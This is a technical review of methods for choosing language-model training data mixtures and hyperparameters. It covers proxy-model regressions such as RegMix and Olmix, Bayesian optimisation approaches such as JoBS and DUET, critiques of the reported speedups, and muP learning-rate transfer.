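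RegMix became the standard baseline. Liu and colleagues trained 512 proxies, each on 1 billion tokens, using mixtures of 17 domains from the Pile, a public text collection. They then used LightGBM, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, to predict the loss on the Pile's web text. This loss had tracked benchmark scores more closely than the loss on Wikipedia. To reduce the effect of prediction errors, they averaged the 100 mixtures with the lowest predicted loss.

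The RegMix study also included 64 models of 1 billion parameters trained on other mixtures. Their average accuracy ranged from 43.7% to 47.9%, so changing the mixture alone shifted accuracy by up to four points. The RegMix mixture gave a lower validation loss than any of the 64. On a slightly larger set of benchmarks it scored 47.3%, compared with 45.1% for the weights that the Pile's creators had chosen by hand and 46.8% for DoReMi's. Training on the Pile's web text alone also scored 46.8%. RegMix clearly beat the hand-chosen weights, but its half-point lead over web text alone is small enough to come from different random seeds.

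CLIMB (2025), by Diao and colleagues, groups text into clusters by meaning and trains its proxy models in several rounds. According to *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026), later rounds concentrate on mixtures with high predicted scores, so CLIMB falls between a single batch and a fully sequential search. The table gives the settings that Chen and colleagues list for these methods and for their own, Olmix.

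| Method | Proxy parameters | Runs | Domains | Regression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data Mixing Laws | 70 to 410 million | 20 | 7 | Log-linear |
| RegMix | 1 million | 512 | 17 | Decision trees |
| CLIMB | 350 million | 112 | 21 | Decision trees |
| Olmix | 30 million | 75 | 24 | Log-linear |

### Seven choices in Olmix

Chen and colleagues developed Olmix while preparing the pretraining of Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. They found little justification for most of the settings in earlier methods, so they varied seven choices one at a time: the size of the proxies, the number of runs, how to sample the mixtures, the type of formula, whether to fit it to each task or to the average, how to limit repetition of scarce data, and how to solve for the best mixture. In most tests, they divided web text into 24 topics and finished by training a 1-billion-parameter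 model on 100 billion tokens.

To choose the proxy size, Chen and colleagues trained proxies and 1-billion-parameter targets on the same mixtures and compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.73 for proxies of 1 million parameters and above 0.89 for all sizes from 15 million up. They chose proxies of 30 million parameters trained on 3 billion tokens, which had a correlation of 0.896.

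This appears to contradict RegMix, whose regression on "1-million-parameter" proxies ranked new mixtures at 1 billion parameters with a correlation of 0.97. However, Chen and colleagues checked the public RegMix code and found that the proxies have closer to 15 million parameters. Liu and colleagues' count leaves out the embedding table, which stores the values that represent each token and can hold most of the parameters in so small a model. In both studies, then, about 15 million parameters were enough, at least for targets of 1 billion. Liu and colleagues also estimate that RegMix's search took a tenth of DoReMi's compute, but if all 15 million parameters take part in the calculations, it took more than DoReMi's.

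The number of runs needed grew linearly with the number of domains, m, whereas some earlier work had assumed quadratic growth. With 6, 12, 18 or 24 domains, 3(m + 1) runs were enough to bring the error close to zero. For 24 domains, that is 75 runs, which together use about 7% of the compute needed to train one 1-billion-parameter target model. The error is the distance from the best mixture found in the same set of searches, so it would not reflect a better mixture that all of them had missed.

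The best type of formula depends on the number of runs, which may explain why each earlier paper reported that its own was best. With 25 runs, a power-law formula called BiMix predicted new mixtures most accurately. With 75 or more runs, the log-linear formula was best, and with 128 runs it also led to better target models than a Gaussian process did. LightGBM needed more than 118 runs for a good fit. It uses decision trees, which assume little about the shape of the relationship and have to learn it from data, so it suits RegMix's 512 runs better than a batch of 75.

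Sampled mixtures usually come from a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of shares that add up to one. Centring it on the natural proportions, in which each domain's share matches its size, gave a target score of 0.765 bits per byte. A centre that Chen and colleagues had reason to think good gave 0.763, a negligible difference, but a poor centre gave 0.797. For topics within web text, leaving some out of each mixture helped, perhaps because some topics are of little use. For sources that developers had already selected for quality, mixtures that included some of every source worked better. Fitting a separate formula to each task gave 0.765, compared with 0.774 for one formula fitted to the average.

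To limit repetition, Olmix requires that

pⱼ ≤ k Nⱼ / R

where Nⱼ is the number of tokens available in domain j, R is the length of the final run in tokens, and k is the number of times the text may repeat. In the three-domain example, suppose there are 25 billion tokens of mathematics for a run of 1 trillion, and k is 4. The share of mathematics cannot then exceed 10%. The best mixture becomes 67.5% web text, 22.5% code and 10% mathematics, and the predicted average rises only from 0.737 to 0.741.

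Chen and colleagues got the best result when they applied the limit only in the last step and let the proxies train on any mixture. Applying it to the proxies' mixtures as well worsened the result from 0.765 to 0.786, probably because the proxies then covered a narrower range of mixtures. The chosen mixture also varied considerably with k. As they relaxed it from two repeats to no limit, the share of software text rose steadily and the share of literature fell.

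The seventh choice is how to find the minimum. With log-linear formulas, a standard solver can find the exact lowest point, but the mixture there did not give the best 1-billion-parameter model. Adding a penalty for moving away from the natural proportions p₀ gave better results:

minimise average fᵢ(p) + 0.05 × Σ pⱼ ln(pⱼ / p₀ⱼ)

If the natural proportions in the example were 90%, 6% and 4%, this would move the answer from 60/20/20 to about 72/15/13. The predicted score would be slightly worse, but the real score can be better because both the formula and the proxies make errors, and the mixture with the lowest predicted score is likely to be one that those errors make look better than it is.

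### When the data change

Developers keep adding, removing and revising datasets while they build a model, and each change can make the old mixture obsolete. Olmix can avoid a full new search by keeping the ratios among unchanged domains fixed and treating those domains as a single block. Suppose a developer with the 60/20/20 mixture adds books. The developer then needs new proxy runs only to find the split between books and the old block. If books should get 20%, the new mixture is 48% web text, 16% code, 16% mathematics and 20% books. A larger block saves more runs. By the 3(m + 1) rule, adding 15 programming languages to 24 web topics takes 120 runs with a full search but 51 with the topics as one block.

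Chen and colleagues tested this with five updates to an initial set of the 24 web topics. They added the 15 programming languages, and then six sources including Wikipedia and scientific papers. Next they reformatted one source, removed another, and finally split the scientific papers into topics, which brought the total to 64 domains. The table compares the total proxy runs and the improvement in bits per byte over natural proportions.

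| Method | Proxy runs | Improvement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full search after every update | 832 | 12.2% |
| Reuse of all unchanged ratios | 216 | 11.6% |
| Reuse of most unchanged ratios | 272 | 12.0% |
| Full search with a similar number of runs to reuse | 216 to 272 | 10.8% |

Reusing all the unchanged ratios gave the 74% saving in proxy runs mentioned earlier. Partial reuse, the middle option, is for cases where old and new domains serve the same tasks. For example, adding code files makes web pages about software development less valuable, so their share needs recalculating too. Chen and colleagues proved that the loss from reuse is at most proportional to the distance between the old ratios and the new best ones, multiplied by a measure of how much the old and new domains affect the same tasks. They have no general automatic way to decide which ratios to recalculate.

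Olmix's 3.05-fold gain in compute efficiency is relative to natural proportions and came from the best of the partial-reuse mixtures. Natural proportions are a weak baseline because they reflect how much text of each kind exists, so ordinary web pages get a large share regardless of their value for the mathematics and coding tasks in the test. Even the least successful search in the table gained 10.8%, and the best gained only 1.4 points more, so most of the gain came from moving away from natural proportions at all. The survey of mixing methods by Chen, Miao and colleagues nevertheless calls proportional sampling a strong baseline, because it takes no compute to find, behaves predictably and minimizes the repetition of any one domain.

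Olmix needs new runs when a dataset's contents change. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CausalMix*, tried to predict the new mixture without any. They worked on fine-tuning, with five domains, and trained 512 models of half a billion parameters on mixtures drawn from different pools of data. They described each pool by three measurements: how hard its text is for a language model to predict, how well written it is, and how complex its reasoning is. Their formula is

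score ≈ g(x) + θ₁(x) ln p₁ + … + θ₅(x) ln p₅

where x stands for the three measurements. The term g(x) covers the effect of the pool itself, and θⱼ(x) is the benefit of more data from domain j in a pool of that kind. To separate the two, Tang and colleagues first predict each run's score and log shares from x alone, then fit the θ values to what is left over.

Tang and colleagues used the formula to choose a mixture for a pool of 800,000 examples and a 7-billion-parameter model. The model scored 62.3 on the benchmarks that had guided the search, compared with 60.0 for equal shares of every domain and 61.3 for a regression without the pool measurements. The gain did not carry over to other benchmarks, where the model scored 48.0, compared with 49.6 for equal shares. A second test gave better evidence of transfer between datasets. They applied the old runs to a new collection of long mathematics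 and coding solutions, and a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 66.7 on mathematics and coding tests, compared with 63.8 for equal shares.

### Choosing more informative runs

Random mixtures are easy to draw, but they may not be the ones that teach the formula most. Mao and Du (2026), in *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment*, point out that food scientists and chemists have long faced the same problem when testing recipes whose ingredients must add up to a whole. The standard formula from that field is

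loss = Σ βᵢpᵢ + Σ βᵢⱼpᵢpⱼ

The first sum gives each domain's own contribution, and the second, over pairs of domains, captures whether two domains work better or worse together than separately. When Mao and Du fitted this formula to the RegMix runs, the four strongest pair effects all involved web text. The coefficient for web text and scientific papers from arXiv was −2.62, so the predicted loss for an equal mix of the two is 0.66 lower than the average of their predicted losses alone. This may be why technical domains that look poor by themselves still belong in the best mixture.

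Mao and Du then used an algorithm to choose mixtures that minimise the average uncertainty of the formula's predictions. Most of these mixtures consist of a single domain or an even split between two. In simulations, roughly 350 runs on the chosen mixtures were as useful for ranking mixtures as RegMix's 512 random ones, a saving that Mao and Du put at about 25%. The simulations used the same type of formula that the method was meant to fit, which favours their method. A real proxy trained only on emails might also behave in ways that a smooth formula cannot capture. A simpler formula would save many more runs: the quadratic one has 153 terms for 17 domains, whereas Olmix's rule would call for only 54 runs.

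### Do small models rank mixtures correctly?

All these methods assume that a mixture which does well on small models will also do well on large ones. Liu and colleagues call this rank invariance, and their results and several others support it. *Domain2Vec* (2025) reports that six mixtures of two datasets ranked nearly the same at 83 million and 1.6 billion parameters. *MergeMix* (2026) applied a mixture found on an 8-billion-parameter model to a 16-billion-parameter model, where it beat a manually tuned mixture.

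These are fairly easy tests. The six mixtures in *Domain2Vec* were 20 percentage points apart, and *MergeMix* only doubled the model size. A high correlation over random mixtures mostly shows that small models can tell bad mixtures from good ones, while a developer must choose among the best few. In Mao and Du's analysis of the RegMix data, a formula with a rank correlation of 0.88 at 1 billion parameters put 86% of pairs in the right order. The pairs it got wrong probably tended to have similar scores. This is consistent with the Olmix result that the mixture with the lowest predicted loss did not produce the best target model.

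Training settings can also change the ranking. Wang, Wu and Lyu (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found that small changes to hyperparameters could reverse which data appeared better, because each dataset has its own best settings. Tuning every proxy separately would take too much compute, but they found that training the proxies with a lower learning rate made their rankings agree closely with those of fully tuned larger models, across 23 ways of preparing data. *Decouple Searching from Training* warns that tiny proxies are often inaccurate on mathematics and code because they have had too little training. Olmix partly avoids this problem by measuring the probability of a correct answer, which can improve long before a small model can produce one.

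When data is scarce, a short run can be misleading about the best mixture even if the model is full size. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, mixed web text with WikiText, a set of good Wikipedia articles containing only 117 million tokens, and measured the loss on unseen WikiText. For a 1.17-billion-parameter model trained on 3.7 billion tokens, the best mixture was 15% WikiText, which meant about five passes through it. In a run one sixteenth as long, the best mixture was all WikiText, because that took only two passes, whereas the same mixture would have taken 32 passes in the longer run.

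Their remedy is to shrink the scarce dataset along with the run. A run one sixteenth as long uses one sixteenth of WikiText, so any given share means the same number of passes as in the full run. This reduced the error in the predicted share from 85 percentage points to 10. But for 30-million-parameter models, the size Olmix uses for its proxies, it increased the error from 25 points to 55. In the full run, these models did best when WikiText made up 75% of the tokens, or about 24 passes through the dataset, but one sixteenth of the dataset was too little for them to learn from. So when good data are scarce, the best share can differ greatly between small and large models. Olmix's limit of four repeats would have prevented the worst mistakes here, but only because four happens to be close to the right number for the larger model.

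Model size may matter even without heavy repetition. Li and colleagues include it in the formula:

L(p, M) = C + Σ Kᵢ / (sᵢ^αᵢ M^βᵢ)

M is the number of parameters, and sᵢ is the share of the mixture that belongs to underlying content type i, such as factual recall. Because βᵢ differs between types, the best mixture can change as the model grows. In the fit, larger models needed more knowledge-rich text and less mathematics and code.

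Li and colleagues tested this in mid-training, a late stage of pretraining that uses higher-quality data. The target was a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only 1.2 billion of its 55 billion parameters for each token. The best human-designed mixture, chosen by trying many on the target itself, had an average benchmark score of 0.496. The mixture from the formula that includes model size scored 0.532. A mixture chosen on small models and used unchanged scored 0.514, which was half that improvement. To fit the formula, they trained most of their proxies at the smallest and largest feasible sizes, with few in between, which gave more accurate predictions than spreading the same compute evenly.

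## Searching mixtures and fine-tuning settings one run at a time

Bayesian optimisation chooses runs one at a time instead of in a single batch, and measuring how much this helps takes a lot of compute. One search may succeed by luck, so a fair test repeats the search several times with each method. Comparing five methods, with five repeats each and 100 trials per search, would take 2,500 training runs. Two studies of data mixtures avoided this by training a few hundred models once and running every method on the stored results. Two later studies of fine-tuning trained new models during the search, which was feasible because each trial was short.

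### A simulator built from 472 runs

Yen and colleagues pretrained 472 models on random mixtures of five kinds of text: Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, code, and posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Of these models, 115 had 20 million parameters, 68 had 1 billion, and the rest were spread over five sizes in between. They then fitted a small neural network to the results to predict a model's loss on seven kinds of text and its accuracy on three benchmarks from its data mixture, size and training length. The network explains at least 95% of the variance in each measure. When they compared search methods, they used the network's predictions instead of training a model for each run a method proposed, so the score was available at once.

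The runs also show how well smaller models and shorter training predict the results of larger, full-length runs. A network fitted to half of the 1-billion-parameter runs explained 68% of the variance in the other half's loss on scientific papers. Adding the 700-million-parameter runs raised this to 92%, and adding all the smaller sizes raised it only to 93%. Most of the benefit therefore came from models close to the target in size, which save less compute, since a 700-million-parameter run took about a third as much as a 1-billion-parameter one. The experiment doesn't show how well the smallest models would have done without the 700-million-parameter runs. The evidence for shorter runs is clearer. For roughly the same compute, 32 runs that stopped before the halfway point explained 82% of the variance in final losses, while 16 full runs explained 69%.

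According to the fitted network, the best mixture changes with model size. Yen and colleagues plotted the predicted loss on scientific papers against the mixture, and the lowest point was in different places for different sizes. This agrees with the formula of Li, Gu and Zhang, in which larger models need different proportions. Training each size at its supposed best mixture would give stronger evidence, because the loss changes little near a minimum and a small error in the fitted network could therefore move the apparent optimum a long way. For example, if the loss at a distance d from the best share is 0.5 × d² above its minimum, a share ten percentage points away raises the loss by 0.005, which is less than the seed noise of 0.008 in *Pre-training under infinite compute*.

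If the best mixture shifts with model size, the search has to train some larger models to detect this. With a product kernel and a constant mean function, when all the results come from one small size, the predicted curve for the large model is a flatter copy of the small model's curve, with the best mixture in the same place.

Yen and colleagues compared three ways of finding the best data mixture for a 1-billion-parameter model. Their method fitted a Gaussian process and could choose the mixture, model size and training length for each trial. Hyperband, which they combined with a random forest, could shorten runs but always used 1 billion parameters. Random search always trained a full-size model to the end. The Gaussian-process method found the mixture with the highest benchmark accuracy 2.6 times faster than Hyperband and 3.3 times faster than random search.

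These speedups apply to a very small budget, equal to about six full runs of the largest model, so random search could test only six mixtures. The same compute would have trained about 600 of the 20-million-parameter models. Yen and colleagues did not compare their method with testing random mixtures on small models, or with fitting a regression to a batch of small models. So their comparison cannot separate the benefit of choosing each trial well from the benefit of using small models.

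The method also needed some hand-set rules. Expected improvement per unit of compute strongly favours small runs, so Yen and colleagues divided expected improvement by compute raised to a power that starts at 1 and shrinks by 1% with every trial. After 100 trials the power is 0.37, so using 100 times as much compute lowers a run's score by a factor of only about five. Chew and colleagues found that several multi-fidelity methods are sensitive to how heavily they weigh compute, and that there is no principled way to set the weight. A developer who applies the method to a new problem may have to tune this rule again.

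### Replaying recorded runs

In ADMIRE-BayesOpt, Chen, Ouyang and colleagues used recorded scores directly, without a fitted network in between. They fine-tuned 460 versions of Qwen 2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba: 256 with 0.5 billion parameters, 128 with 3 billion and 76 with 7 billion. Each model trained on 200,000 examples from Tülu 3, an open fine-tuning collection with 17 component datasets. The runs took 13,119 GPU-hours, and anyone can download the results to test a search method without training a model. For pretraining, the researchers reused the RegMix runs on the Pile at three model sizes.

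Their method scores each combination of mixture and model size by max-value entropy search per unit of compute. Without a preset schedule, it started almost entirely with the smallest models, then used all three sizes, and finished with the largest. The table compares the compute each approach needed to find the best recorded mixture for the largest model.

| Data | All model sizes | Largest size only | Baselines |
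| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Pile, in cost units | 7.73 | 24 | 45 |
| Tülu 3, in hours of training | 94 | about 206 | about 412 |

The method was thus 5.8 times faster than the baselines on the Pile and 4.37 times faster on Tülu 3. The paper's summary gives a larger speedup, "over 500%" on the largest experiments, and the introduction applies that figure to Tülu 3, in a comparison with RegMix. But 4.37 times faster is an increase of 337%, or 437% if equal speed counts as 100%. The Pile result would pass 500% on the second way of counting, but its largest models have only 1 billion parameters. The 4.37 figure is the better one to use because it comes with a stated training time.

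In both results, the "best" mixture means the top entry in a short list of recorded runs. Every trial was a look-up, so the search could propose only mixtures that already had a recorded score, and its final answer had to be one of the recorded runs at the largest size. There were 48 of these for the Pile and 60 for Tülu 3 with a full set of scores.

On the Pile, the baseline's 45 units appear to be 45 runs of a 1-billion-parameter model, which would cover nearly all 48 mixtures on the list. The baseline picked mixtures at random, which finds the best of 48 after about 24 runs on average. But Chen, Ouyang and colleagues averaged the scores of five repeats, and that average reaches the top score only when the slowest repeat finds the best mixture, which takes about 40 runs with random selection. The 5.8-fold speedup is therefore relative to a baseline that is hardly a search method. The tests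 also used a simpler version of RegMix than the original. It fitted a linear formula to mixtures that arrived one at a time, whereas Liu and colleagues had used decision trees and 512 runs.

In a real search, the best mixture probably lies somewhere between the recorded ones. A replay doesn't credit a method for proposing that mixture, or penalise it for confidently proposing an untested one that would perform badly. So the speedup in practice could be larger or smaller than in the replay.

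The final scores differ very little. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 59.19 with the mixture recommended by a search that used only 0.5-billion-parameter models, and 59.35 with the one from a search that used 7-billion-parameter models. Three seeds of a single recipe in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale* differed by up to half a point, so a gap of 0.16 could easily be noise. Noise may also have decided which mixture ranked first, since each mixture had only one run per model size. If seeds shift the average score with a standard deviation of 0.25 points, the highest of 60 equally good mixtures will beat their mean by nearly 0.6 points through luck alone.

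When the scores are this close, the measured speedup depends heavily on the target score. Chen, Ouyang and colleagues report that their single-size method reached its best mixture twice as fast as RegMix with 7-billion-parameter trials, and 19 times as fast with 0.5-billion-parameter trials on the same benchmarks. A developer who would accept a score of 59.19 could use the small models and would gain little from reaching 59.35 faster.

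### What an average score hides

The Pile and Tülu 3 searches both optimised an unweighted average over many benchmarks. With 17 benchmarks, a loss of four points on one lowers the average by only 0.24 points. If one mixture scores four points lower than another on one benchmark but a quarter of a point higher on each of the other 16, the two get the same average and the search ranks them equally.

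In the recorded runs, the 7-billion-parameter model with the highest overall average ranked near the bottom of the whole set on HumanEval, a test of short programming tasks. On several benchmarks, the mixture with the lowest average clearly beat the one with the highest. Chen, Ouyang and colleagues also compared choosing a mixture by all 17 benchmarks with choosing it by the 12 that Tülu 3 developers normally use. The mixture that was best on the 12 did worse overall once the other five were included.

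The risk varies by skill. Scores on HumanEval and on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, changed considerably with the mixture, while scores on two mathematics benchmarks changed little. HumanEval scores became less sensitive to the mixture as the models grew, but scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, remained sensitive at every size. A developer who checks for these losses only on a small model could therefore overestimate some of them.

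One remedy is to set a minimum score for each important benchmark and reject any mixture that falls below it. Another is to keep the scores separate and look for mixtures where no score can rise without another falling. BoLT includes a problem of this kind, with scores for instruction following, mathematics and code. In the model that Chew and colleagues fitted to their runs, better instruction following came with worse mathematics, while code conflicted less with either. The developer still has to decide how much mathematics to give up for better instruction following. Developers who use an unweighted average also make this choice, but without noticing it.

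### Tuning the data and the model together

The best mixture can also depend on the other training settings. Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Bayesian Optimization for Co-optimizing LLM Training Configurations*, tune both at once with a method called JoBS. They work on fine-tuning with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small correction to some of its weight matrices. For a matrix W, the corrected version is

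W′ = W + (α / r) × B × A

where A has only r rows and B only r columns. The number r is the rank, and α sets the strength of the correction. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, A and B together hold 131,072, so training adjusts less than 1% as many. A higher rank allows a more complicated correction but gives the model more room to memorise its training examples.

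JoBS chooses the shares of nine training datasets. It also chooses ten LoRA settings, including the rank, α, the dropout rate, how many layers to correct, whether to start from the front or the back of the network, and which of five matrices to correct in each layer. Chen, Leong and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and measured its accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. Their results show that tuning the data and the settings separately can fail. The model scored 71.9 with default settings, 74.4 with a method that selects varied training examples, and 73.1 with a method that tunes the LoRA settings, but 66.8 with both methods together.

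#### Spending 50,000 training steps

A full fine-tuning run took 1,000 steps and the whole search had a budget of 50,000, so ordinary Bayesian optimisation could test 50 combinations of settings. JoBS begins with 30 full runs, which use 30,000 steps. It uses them to fit a neural network that predicts the score at step 1,000 from the settings and the scores at steps 25, 50, 75 and 100. Every later trial stops at step 100, and the Gaussian process receives the predicted final score. The remaining 20,000 steps allow 200 such trials. The runs that train this predictor count towards the search budget, unlike the 472 runs behind the simulator of Yen and colleagues.

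The prediction step is there because early scores can be misleading. With a poorly matched mixture, benchmark accuracy may fall as fine-tuning continues, so runs can rank differently at step 100 than at step 1,000. Several older early-stopping methods assume that scores only improve.

Thirty full runs are a compromise, since each one uses as much compute as ten short trials. Doing 10 full runs leaves enough compute for 400 short trials, doing 30 leaves enough for 200, and doing 40 leaves enough for 100. Chen, Leong and colleagues assume that the prediction error is proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of full runs. Under that assumption, going from 10 to 30 full runs cuts the error by 42%. Going from 30 to 40 cuts it by another 13% but halves the number of short trials.

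They also derived an upper bound on the average shortfall from the best possible score. If prediction error is the main cause of the shortfall and the slowly changing terms stay fixed, the bound simplifies to

shortfall ∝ 1 / √(N × (50 − N))

This is lowest at N = 25. It is 2% higher at 30, 25% higher at 10 and 67% higher at 45, so the exact number matters little unless it is extreme. Chen, Leong and colleagues put the best N between 25 and 35 when the remaining terms are included. In an experiment with CommonsenseQA, a benchmark of everyday knowledge, 30 gave the best result. They also found that stopping the short trials at 100 steps worked better than stopping them earlier or later.

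The theory treats prediction errors as random noise, which the Gaussian process can average out over many trials. A consistent error is harder to correct. If the predictor always predicts too low a score for settings that start slowly, the search will avoid them, and because it makes no further full runs, nothing will reveal the mistake. Thirty examples are also very few for learning how the result depends on 19 settings and four early scores.

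#### How much JoBS gained

JoBS reached 86.0 on GSM8K, compared with 71.9 for the default settings. The table also gives the best result from combining separate methods for the data and the model settings.

| Benchmark | Default | Best combination | JoBS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 71.9 | 75.2 | 86.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 76.3 | 81.5 | 88.0 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 61.2 | 64.3 | 74.4 |
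| TruthfulQA | 59.8 | 77.0 | 78.0 |
| ARC (school science) | 54.7 | 63.4 | 65.6 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 55.5 | 74.7 | 72.1 |

Much of the 14-point gain on GSM8K comes from the choice of data. The benchmark's own training problems were one of the nine datasets and made up 34% of the mixture JoBS chose, compared with 11% of the default mixture. The test problems were separate, but training on similar questions is an obvious way to improve. However, JoBS selected the mixture from the scores alone and had no information about which benchmark it was optimising.

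Most of the rival methods did not use those scores. The four data methods, for example, aimed for good performance across all nine datasets equally, so they were not designed to favour mathematics. This makes the default and the GSM8K combinations weak comparisons for a method that receives feedback on GSM8K after every trial. For the other five benchmarks, some combinations use ordinary Bayesian optimisation for the data, the model settings or both, with the same feedback. On these benchmarks, JoBS was only one point ahead on TruthfulQA and two on ARC, and it was behind on TriviaQA, but its leads on CommonsenseQA and MMLU were much larger.

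Even the order of the close results is uncertain. In another comparison in the same paper, JoBS scores 76.2 on TriviaQA, 70.4 on ARC and 69.5 on MMLU, each four or five points different from the score above. Choosing the highest of 200 scores on a benchmark also slightly inflates the winning score. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so a score near 86 has a sampling error of about one point. Luck could therefore explain two or three points of the 14-point gain, but is very unlikely to explain all of it.

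In a harder test, with the GSM8K problems removed from the training data, JoBS still found better settings than ordinary Bayesian optimisation and two multi-fidelity versions, so its advantage does not depend entirely on finding the matching dataset. It also worked without LoRA, choosing which layers to train directly. In that test it beat the better of two combinations by five points on the Llama model and by two points on Qwen models of 14 and 32 billion parameters.

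The whole search took about 14 hours on a single Nvidia H200 chip, so Chen, Leong and colleagues could train real models for every trial. At full scale, even partial pretraining runs take too much compute for this approach. The first tenth of a trillion-token run is 100 billion tokens, and 200 trials of that length would use as much compute as 20 complete runs.

### When the developer sees only a score

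A company that can't read its users' encrypted conversations might receive only ratings, which don't directly show which training data would help. *DUET* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2026) applies Bayesian optimisation to this case, tuning the shares of nine datasets using only scores on the unseen task.

DUET also selects examples within each dataset. It estimates how much each example helps a model predict other text from the same dataset, and is more likely to select those that help more. These estimates can be computed once and reused in every round. In an ablation test, Bayesian optimisation of the shares beat a uniform mixture on its own, and selecting examples improved the result further.

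In the main experiments, DUET found better mixtures than DoReMi and other methods that don't use task feedback, even when Chen, Lau and colleagues removed the datasets that matched the task. For GSM8K, the search then had to identify which remaining subjects helped with mathematics. General text such as Wikipedia can still be useful for this task.

The search tried 50 random mixtures, then ten chosen by Bayesian optimisation. In the encrypted-chat example, a company would have to collect ratings for 50 models trained on random mixtures before the method chose its first one. It could use a benchmark for those early trials, but only if the benchmark resembled what users want, which nobody knows in the cases the method is meant for. The experiments also used benchmark accuracy in place of ratings, with noise from randomness in the models' answers. Real ratings would vary for other reasons, including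 weekly changes in who uses the product.

Each round has to start from the same original model. If training continued from the previous round, the score would depend on every earlier mixture as well as the current one, and the Gaussian process would be fitting a function that kept changing. Chen, Lau and colleagues tested the method only on fine-tuning, where restarting each round is feasible, though they expect it to work for pretraining too.

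### Which optimisers do well, and whether simulations can tell

BoLT helps developers choose among the many versions of Bayesian optimisation by comparing them on a collection of test problems. The problems use fitted networks like the simulator of Yen and colleagues, but with noise added to match the variation between real runs. The collection is based on more than 22,000 scores from real experiments. One problem is to tune seven settings, including learning rate and batch size, for fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model with LoRA. Another is to choose a mixture of instruction-following, mathematics and code data that can change halfway through training.

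No method was best on every problem. On the LoRA settings, methods with a Gaussian process generally beat the others after 200 trials. The strongest were the upper confidence bound, LogEI and GIBBON, a relative of max-value entropy search. But TPE, which has no Gaussian process, was ahead of most methods for the first 30 trials. On the data mixtures, Thompson sampling led after 200 trials. It draws a random function from the Gaussian process and tests the setting where that function is highest.

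Chew and colleagues also tested whether trials need to run one at a time. With 200 trials in total, choosing them in batches of five or ten often worked about as well as choosing them singly, although GIBBON did worse in batches. With batches of ten run in parallel, the search takes 20 rounds instead of 200.

These rankings are useful only if the fitted networks behave like real training. The network for LoRA tuning explained 93% of the variance in real scores on random settings, but only 50% on the settings that search methods chose in real runs. A good search concentrates on settings with similarly high scores, and the small differences between them are harder to predict. The networks for data mixtures explained less of the variance on random settings, about 65%, but were nearly as accurate on the settings that searches chose.

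Some of the unexplained variation is noise that no network could predict. Repeated runs of the same mixture differed with a standard deviation of 1.1 points in average score, and repeated runs with the same LoRA settings differed by 2.9 points. The typical prediction error on the settings that searches chose was 0.9 points for mixtures, about as low as the noise allows, but 4.4 points for LoRA settings, so the network also missed real effects there.

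Chew and colleagues checked the simulated searches by running several methods for 50 trials with real training. The real and simulated rankings largely agreed after about 30 trials for LoRA settings and 20 for mixtures. In both kinds of search, a version of expected improvement designed for noisy scores came first and random search last. Each real search had only five repeats, and one unlucky repeat spoiled the winner's average on the LoRA problem.

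Simulated searches therefore seem good enough to show which methods tend to win after a few dozen trials. They are less reliable for measuring a speedup such as 2.6 or 4.37, because that number depends on when a search first reaches the best scores. Near those scores, fitted networks are least accurate at distinguishing settings, and a list of recorded runs has only a few entries.

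## Finding learning rates and batch sizes for models too large to tune

A laboratory that can train its largest model only once cannot compare learning rates at full size, so it has to tune small models and use the results to choose settings for the large one. Many developers reuse a small model's data mixture unchanged, but doing the same with the learning rate often fails because the best rate depends on the model's size and the length of the training run.

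### Why the best learning rate changes

In a layer of width n, the network computes each new value by multiplying n inputs by n weights and adding the products. The weights start out random, so many of the products cancel. A training step moves all the weights in directions that lower the loss, and the effects of these changes largely add up. Adam, a standard optimizer, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, regardless of the gradient's size. If every input has size 1 and the learning rate is 0.001, one step can change a value by up to 0.26 in a layer of width 256 and by up to 4.1 in a layer of width 4,096. A change of 4.1 can make training unstable, so the wider layer needs a learning rate about 16 times lower.

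The best learning rate is also lower for longer runs if the batch size stays the same. A high rate makes quick progress at first, but its large steps keep overshooting, and a long run has time to make the same progress in smaller steps. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), which introduces a tuning method called HyperP, reports that in sweeps of a 208-million-parameter model, the fitted best rate fell from 0.015 for 10 billion tokens to 0.006 for 166 billion, in proportion to the number of tokens raised to the power −0.32.

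A larger batch averages the slope over more text, which reduces noise and makes a higher learning rate safe. According to *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026), the best rate under Adam grows with the square root of the batch size while batches are small, which matches the rule of thumb of doubling the rate when the batch size quadruples. The paper finds that the best rate eventually falls as batches grow further. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports that training on more tokens lowers the best rate at a fixed batch size, but raises it when the batch size is tuned to match.

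### Maximal update parameterisation

Maximal update parameterisation, or muP, sets each layer's learning rate and starting weights so that one training step changes every layer by a similar amount at any width. A developer can then tune a narrow proxy model and use the same base rate for a wide one. In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues worked out the rules for Adam. The table applies them to a proxy of width 256, whose best rate is 0.004, and a target model 16 times as wide.

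| Setting | Proxy, width 256 | Target, width 4,096 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learning rate, embedding | 0.004 | 0.004 | None |
| Learning rate, hidden layers | 0.004 | 0.00025 | ÷ 16 |
| Learning rate, output layer | 0.004 | 0.00025 | ÷ 16 |
| Spread of starting weights, hidden layers | 0.0625 | 0.0156 | ÷ 4 |
| Spread of starting weights, output layer | 0.0625 | 0.0039 | ÷ 16 |

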